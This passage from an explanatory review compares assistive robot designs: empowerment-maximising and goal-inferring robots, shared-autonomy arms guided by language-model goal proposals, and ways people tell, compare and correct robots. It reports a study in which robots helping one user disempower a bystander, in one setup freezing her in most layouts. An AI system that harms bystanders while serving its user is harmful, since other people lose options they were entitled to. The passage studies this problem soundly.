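A robot that moves a box out of one person's path may put it in someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated user and bystander in 400 random grid layouts, 100 for each type of robot. They counted a bystander as disempowered if her actions influenced later states less than they would have with a robot that acted at random.

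| What the robot can do | Bystander disempowered when the robot maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when the robot infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are too large for that. The researchers suggest that the robot pursuing the user's goal freezes the bystander because her movements get in the way. The empowerment robot assumes the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's options, so it has less reason to freeze her. This objection therefore applies at least as strongly to robots that infer goals.

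Yang and colleagues also tried a robot that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment robot had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward. The sum weights both people equally, but other weights are possible, and the measure does not determine whose options should count for more.

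Heitzig and Potham would protect the person with the least power by including a parameter $\xi$ for aversion to inequality. With $\xi=2$, taking away one person's last choice between two options is never worth it, however much three others in the same position gain. The measure counts any two distinct outcomes as a choice, so this holds even if the choice is between two brands of tea, which many people would find too strict.

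### Inferring goals from an open list

Du and colleagues made their case against goal inference with robots whose list of goals never changed. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, let the list change as the person acts. Their robot arm uses shared autonomy, which means that a person steers it with a joystick while it adds movements of its own:

$$a=\alpha a_R+(1-\alpha)a_H$$

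Here $a_H$ is the person's command, $a_R$ is the robot's and $\alpha$ is the robot's share. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes goals, such as opening the oven or picking up the sponge. The robot then compares her joystick movements with the movement that each goal would require, and multiplies the goal's probability by

$$\exp\big(\beta(\cos\varphi+1)\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two movements.

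Suppose the sponge and the oven start out equally likely, $\beta$ is 1, and she steers straight towards the sponge, at right angles to the movement needed for the oven. The sponge's probability rises to 0.73 after one update and 0.88 after two. The robot starts to help once a goal's probability passes 0.8, and even then $\alpha$ is only 0.1, so she can easily overrule it. If her movements point away from every goal on the list, the robot leaves her in full control.

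Twelve participants used the arm for tabletop tasks that the system had no advance information about. Eleven preferred the system to joystick control alone and to two other assistance systems, and the twelfth preferred the joystick alone. Participants completed about as many tasks as with the joystick alone, in about the same time, but spent less of that time steering.

In two of the three scenes, the robot already had a library of relevant skills. In the third it had none, so participants had to steer it through the whole task the first time. By the third attempt, they succeeded every time. One rival system succeeded about 67 per cent of the time in this scene, but only the new system got three attempts. The participants also came from a university campus and had an average age of 22. People with motor impairments, who may need this kind of help most, could respond differently.

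The study included no empowerment robot, but it weakens the argument that goal inference needs a short, correct list of goals from the start. A robot can revise its list, and can stop helping when nothing on it fits. The language model may still miss an unusual goal, particularly since the system discards goals the model proposes only once. In that case the person does the work herself, which is much better than a robot putting a block on her goal.

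People also change their minds halfway through a task. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) notes that this makes a robot's predictions waver, so the robot struggles to help consistently. One remedy is to let the person see what the robot has inferred. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot arm moves to make its inferred goal obvious, even when several objects lie in nearly the same direction. Users understood the robot better and needed less effort to control it than with ordinary shared autonomy.

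### Telling, comparing and correcting

Instructions can reveal wants that behaviour can't. The person trapped in the hall can't walk towards the bathroom while a box blocks the door, so her movements may never reveal that she wants to go there. She can tell the robot in one sentence, but she has to know what she wants, realise that the robot doesn't know and put it into words. The robot must also work out whatever she leaves out.

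A robot can know the goal without knowing how to achieve it. In Fu and colleagues' study, participants told one of the rival systems their goal aloud, yet eight of the 12 ranked that system last, and some complained that it resisted their steering. But speech and steering can work well together. In *Assistron* (2026), people used both to have a robot rearrange objects to match a picture, and they spent half as much time actively controlling it as with a joystick alone.

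A robot that asks questions saves the person from anticipating what it needs to know, but Ellis and colleagues point out that questions interrupt her work. Whether the interruption is worthwhile depends partly on how often she makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong order one time in ten, and errs just as often when confirming it. If the robot acts at once, it does the wrong thing 10 per cent of the time. If it acts only when the order and the confirmation agree, and otherwise starts again, it does the wrong thing about 1.2 per cent of the time. In Heitzig and Potham's model, one confirmation is best for such a person when delay matters only a little, because the extra accuracy from further questions would not justify the delay.

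Comparisons can measure a trade-off that people find hard to put into words. Suppose the robot in the rug room knows that the penalty $w$ for crossing the rug is between 0 and 8 steps. It asks whether its owner would rather have it cross the rug or take four extra steps. If she prefers the detour, $w$ is above 4, and the robot next asks about six extra steps. Three reliable answers narrow $w$ to a range one step wide, and the robot doesn't have to assume a value for $\beta$.

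She can also compare things that she has never done or couldn't do herself, as people did when they taught a simulated robot to do backflips. But each answer gives at most one bit of information, she has to consider both options carefully, and she may want neither. Her answer about an imagined detour may also differ from how she feels when a real one makes her coffee late.

Correcting a robot takes less imagination, because the person can see what it is doing wrong. A correction can also show the robot what to do instead. Fu and colleagues' system records how a person steers the robot arm through a task, then uses the recording to write or improve the skill for next time. But the person has to keep watching, and some mistakes are too serious to correct only after they happen. When the robot receives no correction, that could mean the person approves or isn't watching.

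A robot could combine any of these with empowerment. Heitzig and Potham suggest starting with equal weights on all possible goals and changing the weights as the robot learns what the person wants. In the flat with two boxes, she might want to reach any of 20 squares: 4 in the hall, 12 in the living room and its doorway, and 4 in the bathroom and its doorway. With equal weights, clearing the living room gives her an 80 per cent chance of being able to reach her goal, and clearing the bathroom gives her a 40 per cent chance. If she then says something that makes the robot 80 per cent sure she wants the bathroom, those chances become 20 and 85 per cent. The robot would move the bathroom box first, and it would still have a reason to move the other one later.
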